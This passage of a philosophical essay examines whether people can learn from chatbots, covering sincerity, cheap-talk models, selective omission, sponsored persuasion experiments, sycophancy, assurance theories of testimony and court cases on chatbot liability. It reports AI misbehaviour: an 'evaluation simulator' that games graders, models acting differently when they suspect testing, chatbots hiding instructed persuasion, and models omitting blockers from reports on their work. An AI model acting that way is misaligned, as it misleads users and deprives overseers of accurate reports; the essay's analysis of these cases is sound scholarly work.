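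The proofs depend on strong assumptions. The model and its developers must divide the world into the same variables, the model can't be mistaken about what it observes, and each question must be about the value of one variable. "Capable" means performing as well as possible under every change of circumstances, which no actual chatbot does. The main theorem also shows only that an evaluation simulator is possible, not that one is likely, and real training may well favor some models over others that earn the same marks. If reporting one's own best guess is simpler than predicting the reviewers' opinion, training might favor honesty, but nobody has shown that it is simpler.

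The theorem also leaves open whether researchers could check sincerity by examining a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest using methods that interpret these workings to give feedback during training. Góral and colleagues' steering acts on them, but they measured its success with MASK, which evaluates only answers. An internal check would need an independent way to tell which internal states are the model's beliefs, and that brings back the dispute over whether it has any. Ordinary users can't examine a model's internal workings.

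### What sincerity adds when accuracy is fixed

Suppose a sincere pharmacist and a chatbot with no beliefs have the same likelihood ratio for claims about drug pairs. If the woman knows nothing else that distinguishes them, she should be equally confident after hearing a claim from either, because Bayes' theorem has no term for sincerity.

Sources with the same overall accuracy can make their errors in different places. Suppose two pharmacists each answer 50 questions out of 1,000 wrongly. One is sincere and is wrong where her knowledge runs out, while the other lies whenever a lie would help him sell something, so a customer who asks one of those 50 questions always gets a wrong answer. Testers could discover this by measuring his accuracy on questions about products he sells, without asking what he believes. If nobody has measured it, a customer who knows that a pharmacist is sincere has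 good reason to expect that errors won't be concentrated in those questions.

Sincerity also gives people a reason to expect a good record to continue when incentives change. A new sales bonus won't change a sincere pharmacist's answers, but it might lead the pharmacist who lied for profit to lie about many more products. A chatbot with no beliefs can't be greedy, but MASK shows that its answers may still change when its task changes, even though the facts and its neutral answers stay the same. To rely on such a chatbot, people need evidence that it stays accurate under that kind of pressure, since they can't infer this from its character.

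A sincere speaker's doubts are informative too. A well-calibrated chatbot can provide the same information, whether or not it feels doubt.

For someone who wants the truth, sincerity is mainly useful as evidence that a source will be reliable where nobody has checked. Even that depends on the speaker having mostly true beliefs. Stella's pupils learned about evolution because she taught it without believing it. If she had been sincere, she would have taught them creationism, and they would probably have believed that too.

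## Good faith and the selective use of true statements

Stella was insincere because she didn't believe her lesson on evolution, but she acted in good faith because she was trying to teach her class what the evidence supported. A source acts in good faith if it aims to help the listener reach the truth on the question asked, and doesn't steer the listener through its choice of truths, its omissions or its timing.

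People can also be sincere without good faith. A salesman may believe everything he says but mention only the facts that help him make a sale. He is sincere but not honest, and no single statement of his would reveal this.

Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so omission alone can't be bad faith. The philosopher Robert Audi, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that speakers have to select what to attend to, "not necessarily by conscious choice", and can mislead in doing so. An omission matters when the missing fact would change the listener's answer to her question. The woman on warfarin needs to be told about the risk of bleeding, but not about the drug's history.

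### Three trials out of ten

Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a company's new painkiller. Three were favourable, and seven found that it worked no better than a sugar pill. A woman asks the company's chatbot whether the drug works, and it describes only the three favourable trials, accurately and in detail. Every sentence is true, and if the chatbot has beliefs, it believes every sentence. She wrongly concludes that the drug works.

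Bayes' theorem shows how wrong she would be. Suppose a trial comes out favourable 70% of the time if a drug works and 30% of the time if it doesn't, and she starts with even odds that it works. Each favourable trial multiplies her odds by 7/3, and each unfavourable one by 3/7. After hearing about only the three favourable trials, she would put the odds at about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. If she had heard about all ten, including the seven unfavourable ones, she would put the probability at about 3%.

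Now suppose she knows that there were ten trials and that the company would show her three favourable ones whenever it had them. A useless drug gets at least three favourable results in ten trials about 62% of the time, and a drug that works nearly always does. The likelihood ratio of the chatbot's answer is then only about 1.6, which raises her confidence that the drug works from 50% to 62%. The same three descriptions can justify very different degrees of confidence, depending on how the source picked them.

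This complicates the idea that a source only needs to track the truth. The chatbot would never have called an unfavourable trial favourable, so each sentence tracks the truth perfectly, but its answer to the question she asked barely does. A claim that a source tracks the truth has to be about the conclusions listeners will draw from it, and a test that counts true sentences can miss this failure completely. SimpleQA's short factual questions give a model very little choice about which facts to include.

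A source could produce the same false belief without bad faith. Journals are more likely to publish favourable results than disappointing ones, so a chatbot with no aims might search for trials, find the three favourable ones and report them. But a source with a stake in one product will usually leave out facts in ways that favour it, while a careless source's omissions may favour different products.

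### How much a biased source can convey

People can sometimes learn from a source that has its own aims. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a source can convey when sending a message takes no money or effort and the listener can't verify it. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

Let *s* be how well the painkiller works, from 0 for useless to 1 for excellent, with every value equally likely. Only the source knows *s*. It sends the listener a message, and she then makes an estimate, *y*. She wants to be right, so her loss is (*y* − *s*)². The source wants her estimate to be too high by *b*, the bias, so its loss is (*y* − *s* − *b*)². Both know everything else about the setup, including the size of *b*.

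Suppose a source has a bias of 0.1, meaning that it wants the listener to rate its drug 0.1 too high. If she believed exact figures, a source whose drug rates 0.5 would report 0.6. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the source would report 0.7, and so on. Exact figures therefore can't remain credible, though vaguer messages can.

Suppose the source has just two messages, "weak" for drugs below some cut-off *c* and "strong" for drugs above it. On hearing "weak", the listener's best estimate is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "strong", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The arrangement is stable only if a source exactly at the cut-off doesn't care which message it sends, so the estimate it would like, *c* + *b*, must lie halfway between those two. That gives

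*c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3 and the two estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. A source at 0.3 would like her to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 from each estimate. Any source below 0.3 prefers to say "weak" and any source above it prefers to say "strong", so no source has a reason to lie.

With more messages, each range must be 4*b* wider than the one below it, by the same reasoning. Three ranges at a bias of 0.1 would have to be *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8 wide. These widths add up to more than 1, so the ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, and the source can convey nothing.

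| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Listener's error, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

The last column compares average squared errors. The figures are for the best cases, because there is always another stable outcome in which the listener ignores the source and the source therefore doesn't try to be informative.

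The ranges are narrower at the bottom of the scale. At a bias of 0.1, "weak" leaves a range 0.3 wide, while "strong" leaves one 0.7 wide. A seller's admission that its product is poor is therefore more informative than its praise, and most people already treat sellers this way.

The bias hurts the source as well. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.010 if it could commit to reporting exact figures. But without that commitment, the source would again be tempted to inflate the figures as soon as the listener believed them.

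#### Does a chatbot fit the model?

Some of the assumptions fit chatbots well enough. A chatbot can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one. It may have no aims of its own, but the company that trains and instructs it does, and the cheap-talk model requires only that the source behave as if it wanted a higher estimate. But *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum, with sources that can withhold information but can't lie at the other. A chatbot whose training penalised false statements presumably belongs in between. The assumption that the source knows *s* fits less well, since chatbots are often mistaken about the facts.

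The assumption about the listener is the least realistic. The economists Ottaviani and Squintani explain that in the standard analysis, deception is impossible in equilibrium because the listener corrects for any bias in the message. In the example above, drugs that the source calls "strong" average 0.65, and the listener expects 0.65. Ottaviani and Squintani study naive audiences, who can be deceived.

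Suppose the listener believes every figure she reads, and the source always adds its bias of 0.1 to the true figure, up to a maximum of 1. Her average squared error is about 0.009, compared with 0.031 for the wary listener, so in this model a small bias harms a credulous listener less than mutual suspicion harms a wary one. But the credulous listener's errors all make the product look better than it is. If the bias were 0.5, her average squared error would be twice what it would be if she ignored the source.

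A reader is best placed when he is well informed and most other readers are credulous. If a company inflates its drug ratings by 0.1 because most users will believe them, a reader who knows this can subtract 0.1 and get the exact rating, except for drugs whose true rating is above 0.9, which all get a 1. This case is realistic because a chatbot gives much the same answers to millions of people, but the reader still has to know the size of the bias.

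### When the listener can check

The company's chatbot told no lies in the ten trials, so they aren't really cheap talk. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of such cases in 1981, assuming that a source can withhold information but can't falsify it. Under the right conditions, such a source ends up revealing everything, even if it acts in bad faith.

Suppose everybody knows that a company has run ten trials, and it can either publish the full record or stay silent. A company with ten favourable trials will publish. Silence then means nine or fewer, so a company with nine will also publish, to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies to eight, and so on down to one. Only a company with no favourable trials has nothing to gain by publishing, so the listener can take silence to mean that none of the trials was favourable.

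This works only if the listener knows what the source could have shown her. The woman doesn't know that there were ten trials, so she can't infer anything from the chatbot's silence about the others. A public register of trials would help, and so would asking the chatbot how many trials there were and what the others found. A chatbot that never states falsehoods must then either tell her or visibly decline to answer. Someone who suspects selection therefore learns more by asking what was left out than by checking the statements she was given, which in this case are all true.

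A listener's independent information can make a source's messages less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that this could happen with quadratic losses when the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model has a noisy but unbiased signal of her own. A second opinion is still useful in itself, but a listener who has one can't assume that the first source will convey as much as before.

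### What a good record leaves out

The strongest argument that reliability needs good faith concerns Stella, who in one version of the case teaches evolution because the school board requires it. Audi objects that pupils who take her word are trusting "someone who will deceive them when job retention requires it". However accurate her lessons have been, the pupils have only seen how she teaches when accuracy keeps her employed.

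The argument applies to any source. Suppose one source always aims to help, and another, an opportunist, is accurate only while accuracy serves its interests. They give the same answers to every question on which the truth benefits the opportunist, so a perfect record on those questions has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. A listener who thought that one source in five was an opportunist should still think so after any number of right answers to such questions. On the first question where a lie would benefit an opportunist, she faces a 20% chance of being told one. To learn which kind of source she has, she needs to see what it does when the truth is against its interests.

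Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator, which earns full marks wherever its graders are right, is a machine version of the opportunist. Test records are even weaker evidence if a model suspects that it is being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such suspicion than the model before it.

All this is a good reason not to assume that a source's record will hold under new incentives, but it doesn't follow that nobody can learn from a source that lacks good faith. A pharmacist might care only about keeping his licence, while a regulator compares everything he tells customers with the full evidence and strikes off any pharmacist who gets something wrong or leaves out something that matters. The law fixes this arrangement for years to come, and his customers know about it. He would deceive them if his job required it,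 which is Audi's complaint about Stella. But his job requires him to be accurate and complete, and that couldn't easily have been otherwise. His customers can learn about warfarin from him, and the woman's belief would be as safe as one she got from a kinder pharmacist.

The strength of Audi's objection therefore depends on how likely the incentives are to change. Stella's pupils are in a worse position if creationists might win the next school board election than if the curriculum is secure. Good faith matters because it keeps a source accurate when nobody has set up incentives for accuracy.

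Somebody might object that people are free, so no arrangement can make them as dependable as an instrument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Graham replies to a similar argument that either freedom makes speakers unpredictable, in which case a listener could never have grounds to expect honesty from anyone, or it doesn't, and speakers can be as regular as anything else in the environment. Graham was defending trust in ordinary speakers, but his reply also applies to selfish ones, whose behaviour is sometimes easier to predict.

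Sanford Goldberg describes two cases in which something other than the speaker protects the listener from a false belief. In one, a man sees a milk carton in the fridge of an eccentric writer, who swaps it for an empty one nearly every morning but forgot today. The man tells a friend that there is milk. The writer is standing by and would have corrected him if the carton had been empty. Goldberg thinks the friend knows there is milk. Green replies that the friend is then relying on both men, and knows only once the writer has had time to speak up. That delay matters a good deal with medicines, because a correction is too late once the woman has swallowed the tablet.

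Goldberg's other case is a baseball fan who always announces that the Yankees have won. He looks his listener in the eye when he has read it in the newspaper, but not when it is wishful thinking. A listener who would notice the difference can learn the result from him. A chatbot can't make eye contact, so any such signs would have to be in the text.

Chatbots don't closely resemble the regulated pharmacist. A company can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, and users usually can't see them. The incentives change too. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations, after earlier descriptions of advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". They attribute this to the high cost of running language models and to usage that keeps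 growing faster than revenue.

### Advertising inside the answer

Salvi and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is used to sell products. In January and February 2026, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book each from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used one of five chatbots built on models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

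The researchers also asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
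| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have given about 20%, so conversation alone had little effect, while the instruction to promote had a large one. The five models didn't differ significantly.

The chatbots rarely needed to make things up, and fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. Far more often, they praised the sponsored books, tailored their descriptions to the reader, and gave the other books caveats or a flat line or two. The two tactics that best predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book were adding warnings to the alternatives and describing them dully. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose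 their own tactics, and some readers may have both prompted those tactics and been easier to steer. It is consistent with the example of the ten trials, where the source misleads mainly by leaving things out.

The results for the labels count against the hope that listeners will correct for a known bias. Participants in that group knew that the chatbot was promoting books and could see which ones. In Crawford and Sobel's model they should have discounted the praise, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The text also contained signs of the bias. When instructed to promote, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another, and in more confident language. Yet fewer than a quarter of those participants reported noticing any bias. Most of those who did notice could name a promoted book,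 so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all.

Choosing a novel is partly a matter of taste, so the experiment measured whether chatbots steered people's choices rather than whether they caused false beliefs. After learning about the sponsorship, most participants who had preferred their book to a dollar in cash still did, though the share keeping it fell by about 5 points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted books. Participants had also agreed not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone choosing a painkiller has more at stake and can check, so she may be harder to steer. But she can also be factually wrong about which painkiller is better, in a way that a novel reader can't be about which book to choose.

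### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of how persuasion affects factual accuracy. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade participants of a stance chosen in advance. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. A model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

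The models were most persuasive when told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the share was lower in many of the settings that persuaded best. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell under the same instruction, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and about 12.5 points less accurate. The researchers estimated that a system with every setting tuned for persuasion would make about 22 checkable claims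 per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all conditions, persuasion was associated with the number of claims, and once they allowed for that, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Perhaps a model that has to produce that many supporting facts runs out of accurate ones and starts including inaccurate ones.

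Training a model to copy successful conversations made it 4.9 points more accurate but had no clear effect on how persuasive it was. So pursuing an aim other than truth tends to make a model less accurate, but how much depends on the method developers use.

The 62% figure is for single claims, where it might suggest that bad faith damages reliability without destroying it. The researchers chose each stance in advance, and the model would have argued for the opposite one if they had chosen that, so the direction of its argument was no evidence about which side was right on the issue as a whole. Many political questions may have no true answer, but a chatbot with a stance chosen in advance on whether a painkiller works would have the same defect, even if every claim it made were accurate.

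### Agreement and omission

A user can steer a chatbot away from the truth, even when no sponsor does. Training on reviewers' preferences can encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of truth.

As an invented example, suppose users tell the earlier chatbot, which affirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, what they think. In 40% of cases it simply agrees with them, whether or not they are right, and otherwise it answers as before. It will then agree with 97% of users' true opinions and 43% of their false ones. The likelihood ratio for its agreement falls from 19 to about 2.3, which makes that agreement much weaker evidence that an opinion is true.

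The chatbot's disagreement is still as informative as before. It contradicts 57% of users who are wrong and 3% of those who are right, which is again a ratio of 19. If the woman writes "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" and the chatbot tells her it isn't, she should take that just as seriously. If it agrees, she has learned very little. She would do better to ask without showing which answer she hopes for.

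Unlike a seller's bias, sycophancy pushes different listeners in different directions, so no single correction works for everyone. Testers who ask only neutral questions won't find it. MASK, which compares answers with and without pressure, could in principle detect it if the pressure came from a user's opinion.

Chatbots increasingly carry out tasks and then report on their own work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced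 the omissions.

The name implies an intention to deceive, which an omission alone can't prove. The omission has the same effect on a reader with or without that intention. Suppose the woman's doctor asks such a model to summarise the ten trials of the painkiller, and seven of the files won't open. The model could summarise the other three accurately, but unless it mentions the seven files, the doctor will think the summary covers all ten.

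## Who vouches for what a chatbot says

If the doctor relied on that summary and prescribed a useless painkiller, the patients would want to know who was responsible. If a colleague had written the summary, they could blame the colleague. Someone who vouches for a statement takes responsibility for it, so others can hold them to account if it is false. According to one theory of testimony, vouching gives people the right to believe each other, and a chatbot may be unable to vouch for what it says.

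### Giving one's word

Philosophers call this theory the assurance view. Angus Ross argued for the idea in 1986. Richard Moran developed it in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), as did Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*. The argument has four steps:

1. Telling someone something is more than stating it where they can hear. The teller takes responsibility, towards that person, for its being true.
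2. This gives the listener a right to demand reasons for the statement, and to complain if there are none.
3. The teller means the listener to recognise all this, and recognising it gives the listener a reason to believe the statement.
4. That reason is different in kind from evidence, because it exists only if the teller freely chooses to give it.

If this is right, the woman on warfarin can be entitled to believe that ibuprofen is risky because a pharmacist told her so, even if she has no evidence of how often the pharmacist is right. She would lose that entitlement if she had good reason to doubt the pharmacist.

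Hinchman supports the first step with an example. A woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't doubt her watch but ignores her anyway, he slights her. He wouldn't necessarily slight her by ignoring the same words if he had overheard her saying them to someone else. Hinchman argues that telling someone something invites him to trust the speaker, and that the man turns down such an invitation only if she was speaking to him.

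The second step fits how people defend their beliefs. In Nickel's example in *Assurance views of testimony*, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library. If someone challenges the friend, he can answer that Frost told him instead of searching the catalogue, and then Frost has to give the reasons. Philosophers call this passing the buck. Defenders of the assurance view argue that if Frost's words were just evidence, the friend would have to defend the belief himself.

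Graham fills in the third step in a review of Moran's later book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A speaker wouldn't freely give someone the right to sanction her unless she had good grounds for what she told them. So she probably has good grounds.

The fourth step is the most controversial. When a friend walks to the fridge for another beer, his guests have evidence that there is beer in it, but he hasn't assured them of that unless he tells them so. A footprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it, but an assurance has to be intentional. Graham accepts this difference but thinks an assurance could still be a special kind of evidence. The third step supports him, because there we infer what is probably true from what the speaker has done.

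### Does the assurance do any work?

Taking responsibility for a statement doesn't make it true. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who based much of his work on fraudulent data. Stapel's colleagues had the usual reasons to accept his word, since he was well trained, journals had vetted his work and he had a reputation to lose. On the assurance view, it seems they were justified in believing him, but science might have done better with more independent checks.

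Defenders can reply that people who expect to answer for their statements usually take more care over them. That is plausible, but then the assurance is valuable because it makes the speaker more reliable. A listener could get the same benefit from a source that was just as reliable for some other reason.

Lackey argues this point with an example about an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens in. You and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and are equally good at judging what people say. The friend gave an assurance only to you, but it is hard to see why that would make your belief better supported than hers.

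Benjamin McMyler, who defends the assurance view, insists that Evelyn has only evidence, because nobody offered her anything, but evidence may be all she needs. Moran instead says that Evelyn gets the same reason to believe as you do, though only you have the right to complain. Graham explains this with speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but every driver can expect other drivers to keep roughly to them. This accounts for Evelyn's case, but it also suggests that her belief is supported by a fact about the speaker's incentives, which anyone can use.

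Sanford Goldberg accepts that listeners can pass responsibility for a claim back to the speaker, but argues that they still have duties of their own. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the listener to a client who relies on a lawyer's knowledge of the law but still has to choose the lawyer properly. If the woman on warfarin asked a stranger in the pharmacy queue and he assured her that ibuprofen was fine, she could blame him if he was wrong, but she would have little reason to believe him.

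Hinchman's later work gives assurance a more distinctive role. Nickel illustrates it with Henrik, who can't tell by smell whether some leftovers are still edible. Henrik learns from a brain scanner that Serena believes they are. He may still be unsure, because he has recently had food poisoning and needs a stricter standard than hers. But if Serena assures him that they are edible, she takes responsibility for meeting his standard. Similarly, a pharmacist who tells the woman that a painkiller is safe takes responsibility for its being safe for someone on warfarin, not just for adults in general. A chatbot can also tailor its answer if she mentions the warfarin, but it is unclear whether anyone has taken responsibility for making sure it does.

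### Trust and reliance

Philosophers often distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, uses Goldberg's definition of reliance, on which relying on something to happen means acting on the supposition that it will. Trust adds an expectation about motives. Someone who trusts an adviser expects good advice given for the right reasons, such as caring about the person who asked. Annette Baier therefore emphasised that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed.

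If the woman's home blood-clotting monitor gives a false reading, it disappoints her. But a pharmacist who can't be bothered to look up her drugs and guesses instead betrays her, even if the guess is right and so doesn't disappoint her.

*On the Risks of Resting Assured* (Hinchman, 2017) discusses critics who think the risk of betrayal adds nothing to the risk of disappointment. Hinchman disagrees, but the critics seem right about someone who only wants a true answer. Ibuprofen would be equally dangerous to the woman whether her false belief came from a faulty monitor or a lazy pharmacist. Betrayal matters to her for other reasons, and fear of being blamed for it may make the pharmacist more careful.

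Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, holds that trust is theoretically significant only for the assurance view, though rival theories may also use the word. So someone who rejects the assurance view can deny that anyone should trust a chatbot in this demanding sense and still explain how people learn from one.

If a chatbot can't vouch for its answers, the woman can tell her sister that she learned from a chatbot that ibuprofen is risky, but she can't pass responsibility for the claim to the chatbot. She also loses the indirect evidence that comes from dealing with someone who would suffer for a mistake, which may be most of the evidence she has when she asks a pharmacist she has never met. She needs evidence of the chatbot's accuracy instead. If she has it, she may have as good a reason to believe the warning as the pharmacist's customers do, but otherwise she has less reason than they do.

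### Can a chatbot assert anything?

All this assumes that chatbots can't vouch for what they say. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, whom Almotahari quotes in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, make an argument much like Green's about the credit card company's computer. If an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, they ask, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it?

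Butlin and Viebahn hold that only something open to sanctions can assert, and they would answer that nobody can sanction the computer. In *AI assertion*, they allow that the outputs of models fine-tuned for correctness may have the function of describing how things are, but they think that nobody can sanction these models either. A developer can retrain a chatbot that gives false answers, and the training may use rewards and penalties, but this looks more like recalibrating a thermometer than holding a speaker to account. Butlin and Viebahn also consider whether an AI system could generate an assertion on a person's behalf. The computer's announcement might then be the airport's assertion, with the airport answerable for it.

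Almotahari argues that a chatbot can't assert anything in the way people do when they give their word, because it isn't a cooperative speaker. Cooperative speakers respect each other by taking each other's conversational goals into account and acting accordingly. When one person's respect helps a shared conversation succeed, fairness requires the other person to return it. For example, it would be rude to walk away while someone was halfway through answering a question. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no such respect for the user, since otherwise the user would have to return it.

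Closing the tab may be harmless for another reason. Almotahari suggests that we owe this respect only to beings that disrespect can harm, and that present-day chatbots can't suffer that harm. If so, the user would owe a chatbot nothing even if it took full account of the user's goals. The lack of an obligation would show that the chatbot can't be wronged, but not how well it cooperates.

Even if Almotahari is right, people may still learn from chatbots, as he allows. They might do so in the way they learn from reliable clocks, or in the way macaques learn from each other's calls.

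#### Meaningless text and make-believe

A more radical view is that chatbots can't assert anything because their text doesn't mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues instead that chatbot sentences have meanings and can be true or false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, it seems no chatbot answer is literally true, including the one about warfarin.

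Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, shows how people could learn from such text anyway. On his view, chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe, with the chatbot as a character who speaks. Make-believe can teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot, and so finds out where Crotone is. In the same way, someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" learns the name of the capital.

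Mallory also wants to explain why such users needn't be deluded. In the early days of chatbots, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum called this sort of reaction delusional. Mallory thinks it makes more sense to say the secretary was imagining a therapist while knowing it was a program.

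The woman who asks about ibuprofen probably wouldn't say she was playing a game, and Mallory's account fits her less naturally than it fits the secretary. But even if the account is right, she can still learn from the chatbot, as long as its text depends on the facts. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and leaves it to others to work out how much credence each deserves.

#### Nobody's reputation

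*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) is an essay about people who publish chatbot text as though someone had written it. It argues that a person who asserts something stakes some reputation on it, which lets others keep track of who is reliable about what. They can also question the person, trace a claim back to whoever first made it, and notice when two seemingly independent reports come from the same source. Readers of a chatbot's text have no such person to keep track of, question or trace the claim back to.

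The essay's description of chatbots as unable to run experiments or gather new information is out of date, because AI agents now do both. Users can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, although its explanation of an earlier answer may be made up afterwards. The point about reputation is stronger. People do keep track of which chatbots get things right, and a company can lose customers when its chatbot gets things wrong. But the company may soon replace its chatbot, and a good record for last year's model is only weak evidence about this year's. The worry about hidden common sources also remains, because two people who each repeat the same chatbot's answer may look like two separate witnesses.

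### Substitutes for a speaker's word

Löschke proposes that chatbots which give advice should be credible. Trustworthy advisers, in his sense, act out of goodwill and consider everything that bears on a person's good, while credible ones know their field and are oriented towards the truth. Since a chatbot may not care about anyone, Löschke translates credibility into three design rules: it shouldn't nudge people towards a particular course of action, tell them what they want to hear, or claim expertise it lacks.

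Testers could check all three without deciding whether a chatbot has motives. The first needs careful wording, because a warning about bleeding is supposed to influence what the woman does. The rule should forbid pushing her in ways that the facts don't justify. Löschke also thinks that people should weigh a chatbot's advice alongside their other evidence, instead of replacing that evidence with it, so that they stay in control of their decisions.

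Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that reliability alone doesn't entitle a chatbot to answer a high-stakes question with a flat yes or no, such as when a citizen asks whether a cabinet minister was seriously corrupt. Jülich says the chatbot also needs a certificate, meaning a statement of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest, because people who have to rely on a verdict must be able to challenge it.

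A certificate partly replaces the right to pass the buck. The woman could point her sister to the study or drug table behind the warning instead of sending her to a pharmacist. This is a good reason to prefer chatbots that give checkable grounds, but it doesn't follow that she learns nothing without them. People rarely ask a pharmacist for a certificate. A chatbot could also attach a real study that doesn't support its answer, so somebody has to check that it does.

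### Can the company answer for it?

A company could vouch for its chatbot as the airport might vouch for its loudspeaker, but companies have tried to avoid this in court. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in a Georgia defamation case that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot's statements, and adds that if a chatbot isn't speaking, it is unclear how to classify what it is doing.

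Air Canada made a similar argument and lost. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

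The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear warning that the chatbot might make mistakes would have protected the airline.

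Warnings did matter in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The court ruled for OpenAI partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and in the same conversation ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown the necessary fault on OpenAI's part and had no damages to recover, so the general warning wasn't the only reason OpenAI won.

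The two decisions are compatible, and neither binds other courts. Moffatt believed a company's chatbot about the company's own fares and lost money. Riehl didn't believe the output, and the person who sued was Walters, whom it described. If a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly told the woman that ibuprofen was safe, her case would look more like Moffatt's. If she had asked a general-purpose chatbot with a warning under every answer, the company would have a stronger defence than Air Canada had, but *Walters* wouldn't decide her case, because she would have believed the answer and been harmed.

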